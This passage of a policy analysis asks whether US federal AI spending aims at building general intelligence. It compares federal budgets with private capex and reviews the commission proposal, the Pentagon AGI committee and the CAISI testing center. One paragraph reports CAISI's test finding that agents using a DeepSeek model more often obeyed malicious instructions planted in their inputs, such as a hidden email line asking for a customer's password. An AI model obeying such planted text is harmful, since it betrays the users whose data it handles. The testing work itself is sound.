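They also do little to increase the supply of chips to American AI companies in the short run, since those companies can already buy from Taiwan. Their main value to AI is as insurance. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, plants in Arizona could still supply some accelerators. A government that expected AGI would want this insurance, but so would one worried about the supply of chips for cars, phones and missiles. The timetable suits a long-term industrial policy better than a race to AGI in the next few years. Micron does not expect to open its first New York factory until 2030, and some projects have milestones as late as 2033.

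The award terms offer better evidence, because officials negotiated them company by company. Commerce gave the most weight to economic and national security, and considered AI as one of several industries that would benefit. Some companies promised the Pentagon priority access to important technologies. Officials could have asked for similar access to accelerators for a federal AI project. GAO's accounts of the awards mention no such condition, although they do not cover Secure Enclave.

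## How does federal spending compare with private investment?

Private companies spend far more on AI than the federal government does. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The official request for federal AI research was $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. Because the two sums pay for such different things, the ratio between them, about 260 to 1, means little. Comparisons of more similar spending show a smaller gap, though companies remain well ahead.

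If companies are already building AGI, a government that wants it may see no need to fund it. Even a huge gap between federal spending and private investment would therefore not show that the government has no interest in AGI.

### What the companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the companies' capex guidance for 2026 as of the end of October.

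| Company | Expected capex in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. Over $210 billion of that came in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May, so its figures cover a different period. In December 2025 it told investors to expect about $50 billion in spending for fiscal 2026.

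The four companies have given only verbal guidance for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the group will likely spend $1 trillion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would spend more than $1 trillion.

Frontier labs mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's computing bill has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, according to calculations in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

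AI companies' cloud bills overlap with the cloud providers' capex. When Amazon buys servers and rents them to Anthropic, Amazon records the purchase as capex and Anthropic records the rent as an expense, so adding the two would count the same servers twice. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic's own capex was only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

### Why the headline ratio misleads

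Capex covers much more than AI. Amazon builds warehouses as well as data centers, and AWS, its cloud unit, accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of its $78.7 billion in capex in the third quarter. AWS customers also use its servers for ordinary work such as running a bank's website or storing a retailer's sales records. At Alphabet, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest went to data centers, which can last up to 40 years.

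Much of the AI computing that companies buy does not go toward building more general systems either. Epoch AI concludes that frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Fitzgerald also tracks mentions of superintelligence in the companies' quarterly results, and counted none at Amazon or Alphabet. Amazon's management talked about growth in cloud revenue instead.

Most federal AI research money goes to grants, which pay for people. A $500,000 grant that supports two graduate students for three years may produce several papers and no lasting equipment. A company would record this work as a research expense, so its capital expenditure is the wrong comparison for federal research spending.

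### Research with research

Anthropic offers the best recent comparison, because its filing for a stock market listing separates research from customer service. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and that serving customers took less than a third. Taking "most" to mean just over half gives a cautious figure:

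- Anthropic's research computing, six months: at least 50% × $8.9 billion ≈ $4.5 billion
- all federal AI research, fiscal 2025 estimate: $4.2 billion

One company therefore spent at least as much on research computing in six months as the government planned to spend on all its AI research in a year. Including salaries would widen the gap, but Epoch AI, which breaks down spending at several AI companies, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

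Core AI research, which excludes projects mainly about something else, is a closer match. The fiscal 2026 request for it is $1.8 billion. Anthropic is spending on research computing at a yearly rate of at least $9 billion, about five times as much, and the ratio for general methods alone must be higher.

The gap between private and federal spending is new. In 2023 the government spent $3.1 billion on AI research, about seven times Anthropic's total computing bill of $433 million. Federal spending on AI research grew modestly over the next two years, while Anthropic's computing bill grew more than twentyfold by 2026.

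A dollar spent on public research may still advance the field more than a dollar spent on private research. University researchers usually publish their results, so every lab can use them, whereas much of what Anthropic learns from a failed training experiment stays inside the company. Its rivals may then pay to repeat it.

### Computing with computing

Government and university machines used to dominate this kind of computing. Epoch AI estimates that companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year over the period and private capacity 2.7-fold. If both rates continued from the 2025 ratio of 4 to 1, two more years would give

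4 × (2.7 ÷ 1.8)<sup>2</sup> = 9,

or nine units of private computing for every public one, a private share of 90%.

These shares are worldwide figures from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a dataset that covered only 10% to 20% of global capacity in March 2025 and that Epoch no longer maintains. It would not include a secret government cluster. But the trend fits what is known about individual machines. In May 2025, the largest known public-sector system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

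Analysts compare newer machines in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. One Blackwell chip equals roughly 2.5 H100s. The table applies that factor to the 100,000 chips planned for Solstice, the Energy Department's largest announced machine, and to the roughly 370,000 chips that the Pentagon might buy through its $29.5 billion AI Arsenal.

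| Computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Solstice, planned | About 250,000 |
| Meta's Prometheus site, May 2026 | About 760,000 |
| AI Arsenal, requested but not funded | About 925,000 |
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | About 1.7 million |
| World total, January 2026 | More than 15 million |

The figure for Prometheus comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world total comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Solstice would have a third of the computing power that Prometheus had in May. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, every seven months of delay would halve Solstice's size relative to the record. The department will share the machine with its partners, so the government will have only part of that computing power for its own use.

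The AI Arsenal is the exception, since it would exceed the May 2026 record, though not at a single site.

Electricity use shows a similar gap. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest private site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, roughly 35 times as much.

### One program and one model

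NAIRR, the program that gives researchers access to computing, has $30 million for fiscal 2026. Labs rarely publish the cost of training a model, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 Blackwell chips for three months, or about 2,160 hours, at $4 per chip per hour:

100,000 × 2,160 × $4 ≈ $864 million.

That is the same amount of computing as the three-month run on Solstice described earlier, or about 40 times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The rental price is an assumption, and the sum leaves out staff, data and the many smaller experiments that come before a large run.

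NAIRR's yearly funding would cover 3.5% of the cost of this run. It would not have paid for GPT-4 either, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 had cost more than $100 million. The $265 million that Congress provided in 2025 for the kind of AI work Genesis now does would cover 31% of the run, and NSF's entire AI request for fiscal 2027, $655 million, would cover about three-quarters.

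A small program faces obstacles besides limited funding. Anthropic can spread the cost of a training run over millions of paying users, but NAIRR can't do this because it provides computing for free.

### What a Manhattan Project would cost now

The government has paid for crash programs before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973. The last column below shows what each program's share of the economy would equal with a US gross domestic product (GDP) of $32 trillion, roughly the 2026 level.

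| Program | In today's dollars | Total as a share of one year's GDP at the time | The same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $40 billion | About 1% | About $320 billion |
| Apollo | About $260 billion | About 3% | About $1 trillion |

Adjusting for prices shows what the same goods and wages would cost now. The share of GDP is a better guide to how much of its resources the country gave up, because the economy has grown far faster than prices. By a Congressional Research Service estimate, each program reached about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. Today that would be

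0.4% × $32 trillion = $128 billion.

At $80,000 per installed chip, $128 billion would buy 1.6 million Blackwell chips, or about 4 million H100 equivalents. That is more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An AGI program on this scale could therefore have been larger than any single lab's effort, at least at first.

Estimated federal spending on AI research for fiscal 2025 is $4.2 billion, or about 0.013% of GDP, one-thirtieth of the peak-year level. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing would reach 36% of that level, but the Pentagon presented it as a one-time infrastructure purchase.

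By contrast, the four companies' capex of about $730 billion equals about 2.3% of GDP, more than five times the peak-year share of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, though some of the money goes to other uses and other countries.

Private funding also makes the historical comparison hard to interpret. Nobody could have sold an atomic bomb or a Moon landing to ordinary customers, so the government had to pay the whole cost. AI companies can sell products at each step on the way to AGI. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from models that fall short of AGI.

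### Could a government want AGI and spend nothing?

Suppose officials are considering a $50 billion federal project to build AGI within ten years. They ask how much the project would improve the chance of getting there. If *V* is what AGI is worth to them, *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance of reaching it without the project, *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it and *C* the cost, they should pay only if

*V* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) > *C*.

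The table compares a government that values AGI at $1 trillion with one that doesn't care whether AI becomes general. All the probabilities are invented.

| | Companies have plenty of money | Private money dries up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI without the project | 80% | 10% |
| Chance with the project | 82% | 60% |
| Expected gain for the government that wants AGI | $20 billion | $500 billion |
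| Its choice | Spend nothing | Spend $50 billion |
| The indifferent government's choice | Spend nothing | Spend nothing |

While private money is plentiful, the two governments have identical budgets. The absence of AGI spending then shows only that officials value AGI at less than $50 billion ÷ 0.02, or $2.5 trillion, which rules out very little. If private money ran out and the government still spent nothing on AGI, the limit would fall to $50 billion ÷ 0.50, or $100 billion, and low spending would be good evidence that officials did not want AGI very much.

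Samuelson's point about the shopper applies here too. A person who never buys apples may dislike them or may have an apple tree.

The example assumes that officials don't mind who builds AGI. Suppose instead that they would pay an extra $80 billion to have their own system, and that the federal project has a 50% chance of producing one. The expected gain then rises by $40 billion, to $60 billion even when companies are well funded, and the project becomes worth its cost. A government that wants AGI for military advantage would therefore have reason to spend nothing only if it trusted companies to provide what it needed, or believed it could compel them to.

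Relying on industry also makes sense only if companies are trying to build AGI, as at least some labs seem to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would help build better AI. A government that wanted more general systems could reasonably expect Anthropic and its rivals to keep working on them without a subsidy.

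### Analysts on both sides

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, doubts that the government can compete with industry in AI. In *government's role in AI*, he describes trying to do so as "ice skating uphill", because industry leads in AI research and infrastructure and attracts the people who work on them. IFP doubts the Energy Department's attempts to lead in computing for similar reasons. The official statement that federal AI research "complements industry investments" also fits a division of labor in which industry leads.

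Lockwood's notes also quote opposing evidence from *The Returns of Government R&D*, by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens. The study credits government research with a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War and finds that nondefense research is substantially underfunded. This evidence concerns research in general and comes from decades when companies spent much less on computing than they do now. It supports paying for work whose benefits no single company can capture, such as new learning methods, more than it supports buying another training cluster.

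OpenAI wants the government to spend more on computing. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), the company's chief of global affairs, wrote that the government "has underinvested" in secure computers that can run frontier models. He proposed a government-controlled supply of "strategic compute" and compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the national oil stockpile. OpenAI has an interest in this, since more government computers would give it more places to sell its models. The letter still shows how a frontier lab sees the division of labor between government and companies, because Lehane asks for computers to deploy models that companies have already trained and does not propose that the government train one.

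In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would come to see superintelligence as too important to national security to leave to startups. On his account, low spending could mean that the government has not yet taken AGI seriously, and that could change quickly. It would not then reflect lasting indifference or a deliberate decision to rely on industry.

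### What would tell the two readings apart?

**A plan for a collapse in private funding** would be the clearest evidence that the government is counting on companies to build AGI, but no such plan is public. The nearest thing to a test came in November 2025, after OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested a federal "backstop" for financing AI infrastructure and then withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He added that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed.

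His statement was about one company failing, so it leaves open what the government would do if investors abandoned all AI companies. Officials who planned a rescue might also deny it, since promising one would encourage companies to borrow recklessly.

Private funding is under some strain. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, and the four largest spenders' combined free cash flow over the past year fell 70%, to $62 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that capital spending at those four and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the same quarter. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports that investors have begun to object.

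A sudden stop in spending still looks unlikely. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, about $441 billion of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments of either size would keep money flowing to data centers for years if Anthropic can pay.

**Contracts that secure access** would also point to reliance, depending on their terms. Any large employer might sign an agreement to use today's chatbots. A guaranteed right to each new model before its public release, or to a model's weights if its developer went bankrupt, would make more sense for a government that expected AI to become far more capable. The Pentagon mentioned no such rights when it announced its four agreements with frontier labs, although classified terms could exist.

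The government may also believe it can get access without a contract. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the President require companies to put national defense orders first. The Pentagon threatened to use it during its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, though how far the act lawfully applies to AI models remains untested. The threat shows how much officials wanted unrestricted use of an existing model, but it is weaker evidence of whether they want AGI.

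A government that intends to rely on industry would have reason to buy computers for running companies' models. Lehane gives the example of Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that has run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. He also cites a *New York Times* report from May 2026 that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies "to catch up on AI". White House approval is not an appropriation, and the headline alone doesn't show what the agencies would buy. If they spent all $9 billion on chips at $80,000 each, they could buy about 112,500. The phrase "catch up" suggests that the agencies are behind the companies, which is hard to reconcile with a secret federal lead.

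The supercomputers that the Energy Department shares with companies are also consistent with officials treating private capital as a substitute for appropriations. When the department announced its AMD partnership, it said this model would cut the time needed to set up a machine from years to months. But a department that cared only about fusion and battery research would also want cheaper, faster computers.

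Even if money stayed plentiful, the government's response to a slowdown would show whether it was counting on private labs to reach AGI or was indifferent to that goal. Suppose the leading labs agreed to stop training larger models for two years because they could not control them. A government that was counting on them would have to press them to resume, find other companies or start its own project, while an indifferent government could let the pause continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out slowing down alone, so this test would probably require the whole industry to act together, which it has not done.

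**Contingency planning** is the only item on which new evidence is due soon. The Pentagon committee that Congress ordered to study AGI must report by January 31, 2027. A report that listed conditions under which the government would build its own system, such as a lab's failure or a Chinese lead, would be strong evidence that current spending reflects reliance on companies. A report that covered only how the military should adopt commercial models would fit either reading.

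## Does any federal line aim at general intelligence?

No public federal budget line is known to pay for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few federal documents mention AGI or superintelligence, but only one provides money, and it funds applied science under a new label rather than any of the work that actually concerns AGI.

### Where the words appear

The simplest way to look for an AGI program is to search budget documents for "artificial general intelligence", "AGI", "superintelligence" and looser phrases such as "human-level". Someone then has to read each hit in context, because the abbreviations have other meanings. In tax and farm law, "AGI" means adjusted gross income. "SI", short for superintelligence, is also the abbreviation for the International System of Units, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looks after in the United States. In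 intelligence documents, it can mean "special intelligence", a category of secret material.

Searches for looser phrases produce more false hits. For example, Section 1535, the part of the fiscal 2026 defense policy law that names AGI, takes its definition of AI from a 2018 law that covers, among other things, systems designed to think or act like a human. That wording is part of the Pentagon's legal definition of ordinary AI, even though it sounds like a description of AGI.

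Some of the genuine search hits are bills. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records a July 2025 proposal for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers a proposal that would ban "superintelligence" and uses the word in its older sense of AI far beyond human ability.

| Document | Term | Money | Purpose |
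|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's annual report, November 2024 | AGI | Recommends funding, names no sum | Build AGI |
| Senate Bill 2604, July 2025 | AGI | None; never enacted under that name | Create a Pentagon committee |
| Section 1535, enacted December 2025 | AGI | None | Planning and oversight |
| Casar and Sanders proposal, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Not a budget line | Ban it |
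| Executive Order 14434, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | None | Rename AI |
| Energy Department awards, October 2026 | Super Intelligence | $159 million, awarded | Applied science |

None of these is a budget request or an appropriations law. But the table draws on statutes, bill listings, award notices, and legal and press coverage. Without a word-by-word search of the fiscal 2026 and 2027 requests, appropriations laws and committee reports, it cannot rule out that the terms appear there. A small item would be easy to miss. The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 bill for commerce, justice and science alone would provide $77.3 billion, and an instruction to spend $5 million studying AGI might take up one sentence of the accompanying report.

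### How a renaming spoiled the search

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a passage saying the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies.

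The technology covered stays the same. Giella reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An email spam filter fits that definition, so it now counts as a form of Super Intelligence in federal usage.

The Energy Department's October awards show the effect. In July, the department announced Genesis Mission projects to accelerate "AI-driven" discovery. Its next announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the new term, "super intelligence" (SI), in most of its project descriptions, although the teams had chosen many of their titles when the term was still "AI". MAESTRO, for instance, stands for "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", but the department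 calls it an "SI platform" for managing underground heat reservoirs. A project called "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" will "harness SI" to extract rare-earth elements. Another will enlarge a database of RNA structures to train "SI models" that could help engineer crops.

Someone running a text search for "super intelligence" would find this notice and might count $159 million as federal superintelligence research, but would miss the July projects, which belong to the same program and do the same kind of work.

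The error could become much larger if the White House applies the order to its next yearly count of AI research. The whole total, which was $2.8 billion in the last request, would then be counted as spending on Super Intelligence, even though its purpose would not have changed.

The fiscal 2026 and 2027 budget requests and the House committee's May 2026 report came out before the order, so their wording is still usable. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by a Washington law firm, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their old wording. The President's fiscal 2028 request will be the first written entirely under the order.

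Congress is outside the executive branch and can choose its own terms. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicting that from 2027 Congress will use "SI" only for a large language model at or near superintelligence. If Lieu is right, agencies will use "SI" for any AI in their budget requests, while Congress will use it for something close to superhuman AI in the laws it passes in response.

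The names of new bodies add to the confusion. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports on a group that includes the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary. The work Giella describes is guidance on how companies should comply with the law, though the group's name could suggest a program to build superintelligence. The State Department also calls Pax Silica, its agreement on AI supply chains, an effort on Super Intelligence.

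A proper definition might help. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, 60 days to propose one, until November 28. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that Kratsios must also address possible changes to the statutes that mention AI and any further executive action. No proposal had appeared publicly by early December, and Giella was still giving the borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may have submitted something privately, but it would be only a draft, because changing the statutory definition would require an act of Congress.

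The new name does not fit well with an ambition to build superintelligence, because the order applies the name to technology that already exists. An administration planning a superintelligence project would want a word for the technology it did not yet have, and the order has already used the most natural one.

### The commission that asked for an AGI program

The clearest proposal for federal AGI spending came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. According to MeriTalk, the first of 32 recommendations to Congress in the commission's November 2024 report was to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

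The commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between federal agencies and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Despite the project's name, it did not propose a government laboratory like Los Alamos. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defense purchasing system. A manufacturer with two buyers for one batch of electrical transformers, for example, must fill the DX order first.

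This proposal makes AGI its goal more clearly than any existing program does. But the commission did not estimate the cost or set tests for whether a system was general enough. Critics also objected that the commission offered little evidence that China was running its own crash program, although the case for a race depended on one.

The commission can only advise, so its report is evidence of what its members wanted. No appropriation for the program is known to have followed, and neither of the two defense policy laws Congress has passed since the report created the program. The Genesis Mission has been described in the most similar language. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) also likened it to the Manhattan Project, but with scientific discovery as the goal.

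The White House never requested money for the program, and members of Congress are not known to have voted to strike it from a bill, so the lack of funding is weaker evidence than a refusal would be. Many advisory commission proposals fail because nobody in Congress takes them up.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

In Section 1535, Congress required the Pentagon to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) lists the other members, including the second-ranking officers of the services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer.

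The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, "world models" that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, AI agents, and chips modeled on the brain. It must also consider how commanders could override an advanced system, and what to do if an adversary gets AGI first.

Congress told the committee to analyze trends, develop strategies, and formulate a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of advanced systems. It did not tell the committee to design or train any. Even the item on infrastructure is about something a buyer would ask, namely what the Pentagon would need in order to deploy new systems at scale.

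One provision could still lead the Pentagon to build its own models. The committee has to set measurable goals that help the Pentagon decide on "resourcing, programming and budgeting", and the chief financial officer will take part. If the members conclude that commercial models will never be safe enough for nuclear command and recommend that the Pentagon train its own, their estimate of the money and staff required could become a budget request. Congress has not yet funded the estimate or the project.

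In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget. It has to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its senior members will delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who will write whatever satisfies the legal requirement.

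As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public evidence that the committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce it, and Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that the Pentagon neglected it. Still, that lack is hard to reconcile with an urgent national effort to reach AGI.

The name change between the Senate bill and the final law is weaker evidence. Lawmakers may have dropped "Artificial General Intelligence" from the title because they were uncomfortable with the term, but the committee's duties still mention it several times. The broader title also suits a committee that has to study advanced AI of any kind.

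The committee's findings should be easier to check than most defense planning because its main report must be unclassified and public, although it can have a classified annex. The committee continues until the end of 2027.

### The center that tests frontier models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the main civilian office that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, giving more weight to national security and competition with China.

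The statement explaining the fiscal 2026 appropriations law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand that work through CAISI. The $10 million is often described as CAISI's budget for the year, but it is a maximum, so NIST could spend less on the center and still follow the instruction. The center might also draw on NIST's general staff and laboratories, in which case $10 million would understate its resources.

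The money is also not a large expansion. The $55 million minimum is almost the same as the $54 million that the White House counted as NIST's AI research in its fiscal 2026 request. In fiscal 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the center's predecessor. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from House members to the appropriations leaders, urged Congress to fund NIST's AI work fully for fiscal 2027, but Congress has not settled the amount.

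The center's tests cover abilities that matter for security, such as hacking and biology. It gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. That November, the center's predecessor and its British counterpart published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, the model had to make other machine learning systems faster or more accurate. It averaged 57%, where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant matching the best human result. The best earlier model tested averaged 48%.

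This is close to a milestone an AGI program would need. A system that can improve other AI systems might speed up AI research, and the scale compares the system directly with people. But the government was grading a model that Anthropic had already paid to train, and would have learned something useful from either a high or a low score. In an AGI program, a low score would mean the builders had more work to do.

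CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025, it reported that agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as agents using leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. An agent summarizing a customer's email, for example, might find a hidden line telling it to send out the customer's password. The finding helps an agency decide which models to avoid, but it doesn't make any model more capable.

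CAISI's $10 million budget allows little more than testing. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits and equipment, it pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Anthropic spent roughly $25 million a day on research computing in the first half of 2026, a rate that would use up CAISI's budget in less than ten hours.

Other recent measures concern oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs agencies to strengthen government systems against AI-enabled attacks and work with companies on AI security. The order also contains a section on deploying frontier models securely and a small budget provision. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the budget director 30 days to find out whether existing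 grant programs have money for people developing AI that detects software flaws. Any such grants would support only that application and would use money Congress had already provided.

### Paying to build and paying to watch

A program to build AGI would give the government or its contractor a trained model, whereas a program to watch for AGI produces test results, forecasts and rules. Both need people who understand frontier models, and both might be described in the same words, so a document that mentions AGI can mislead readers about which kind of program it covers.

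A government that feared AGI would want early warning so that it could slow the technology down, but one that wanted AGI might also want early warning, so that it could buy the first working system. CAISI's tests and the steering committee's forecasts would serve either government equally well.

Measuring AI systems can indirectly help the companies that build them. When CAISI tells a company that its agent is easy to hijack, the company may fix the problem and gain customers who would not have trusted the agent before. A good public test of AI research ability would also give every lab a target to train for. These benefits are by-products of money that Congress provided for measurement, so they should not be counted as AGI spending.

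The Pentagon's rules for assessing AI focus on products already in use. Section 1533 of the same defense law requires a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used only for research and not yet deployed are exempt. The assessments would therefore miss an experimental general model in a Pentagon laboratory, so they could not rule out that one exists.

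### The case that some line aims at general capability

The best case that the government is already paying for AGI rests on the Pentagon's computing request, not on program labels. The $46 billion requested for Sovereign AI Infrastructure would buy enough chips for several frontier models, and the plans include a "strategic training core". The Pentagon would hardly need that much training capacity for ship recognition alone. A few months before the request, Congress had told the department's leaders to plan for AGI.

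The department's leadership also seems willing to accept the risks of moving quickly. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. People worry about it most in very capable systems, so the remark at least suggests that Hegseth was thinking of more than routine office software.

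The classified $2.4 billion request for AI-Enabled Deterrence could also pay for training a general model. On this account, DARPA's reasoning programs supply some of the methods, and the Genesis Mission's agents provide practice in combining them. The lack of an AGI label is weak evidence against such an aim, since DARPA has presented broad research as military projects before.

The weakness of this argument is that no known document links the computers, the DARPA research and the Genesis agents as parts of one program. They belong to different budgets, and their managers report to different people. An AGI program would need an office to combine the results into one system and test it, and there is no public sign of one. The training core could just as well be used to adapt commercial models to classified data. The timing is also awkward, because the Pentagon asked for the computers in April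 2026, nine months before the steering committee's estimate was due and when the committee may not have existed.

### The case that no line does

The opposite case begins with the fact that when officials want the most capable AI, they buy it. Basumallik and colleagues describe a national security memorandum that President Trump issued on June 5, 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The Pentagon's earlier contracts with frontier labs follow the same approach.

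Congress is moving in the same direction. The House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, as Basumallik and colleagues summarize them, cover autonomous weapons, adversaries' AI, reports of AI failures, faster and wider use of agents, and competition among suppliers. These provisions govern how an organization uses AI. By then, lawmakers had known about the commission's AGI proposal for more than a year and had funded no program like it.

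The published budget is strong evidence that no federal line aims at general intelligence, because every large line has a stated purpose other than building a general system. The evidence is weaker for federal spending as a whole, which may include classified programs or small research grants that happen to advance general methods.

The table compares the main candidates with the goal, milestones and scale that would together indicate an AGI aim.

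| Candidate | Goal | Milestones | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's AGI program | Build AGI | None proposed | No sum, and no known funding |
| Steering committee | Plan for AGI | A policy and a report | No money of its own |
| CAISI | Measure companies' models | Tests of several abilities | Far too small; up to $10 million |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | Computing for the military | None for general ability | Large enough, but only requested |
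| AI-Enabled Deterrence | Classified | Classified | Possibly large enough, but only requested |
| DARPA's current reasoning programs | Better reasoning, mainly in mathematics and science | Mostly within one field | Far too small for a frontier model |
| October Genesis awards | Faster research in particular fields | Specific to each project | Far too small for a frontier model |

The commission had the goal, CAISI has something like the tests, and the Pentagon has asked for the computers, but no public budget line combines all three. AI-Enabled Deterrence is the only candidate for which the published record doesn't settle the question.

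To settle the more important case, the $46 billion, the Pentagon would need to publish what share of the training core it intends for general models and how it would judge them, which would reveal little that is secret. The line would count as general capability rather than infrastructure if the plan reserved half the chips for one model and tested it on unfamiliar work in law, medicine and engineering as well as military planning. It would remain infrastructure if the schedule divided the time among radar, translation and logistics teams.
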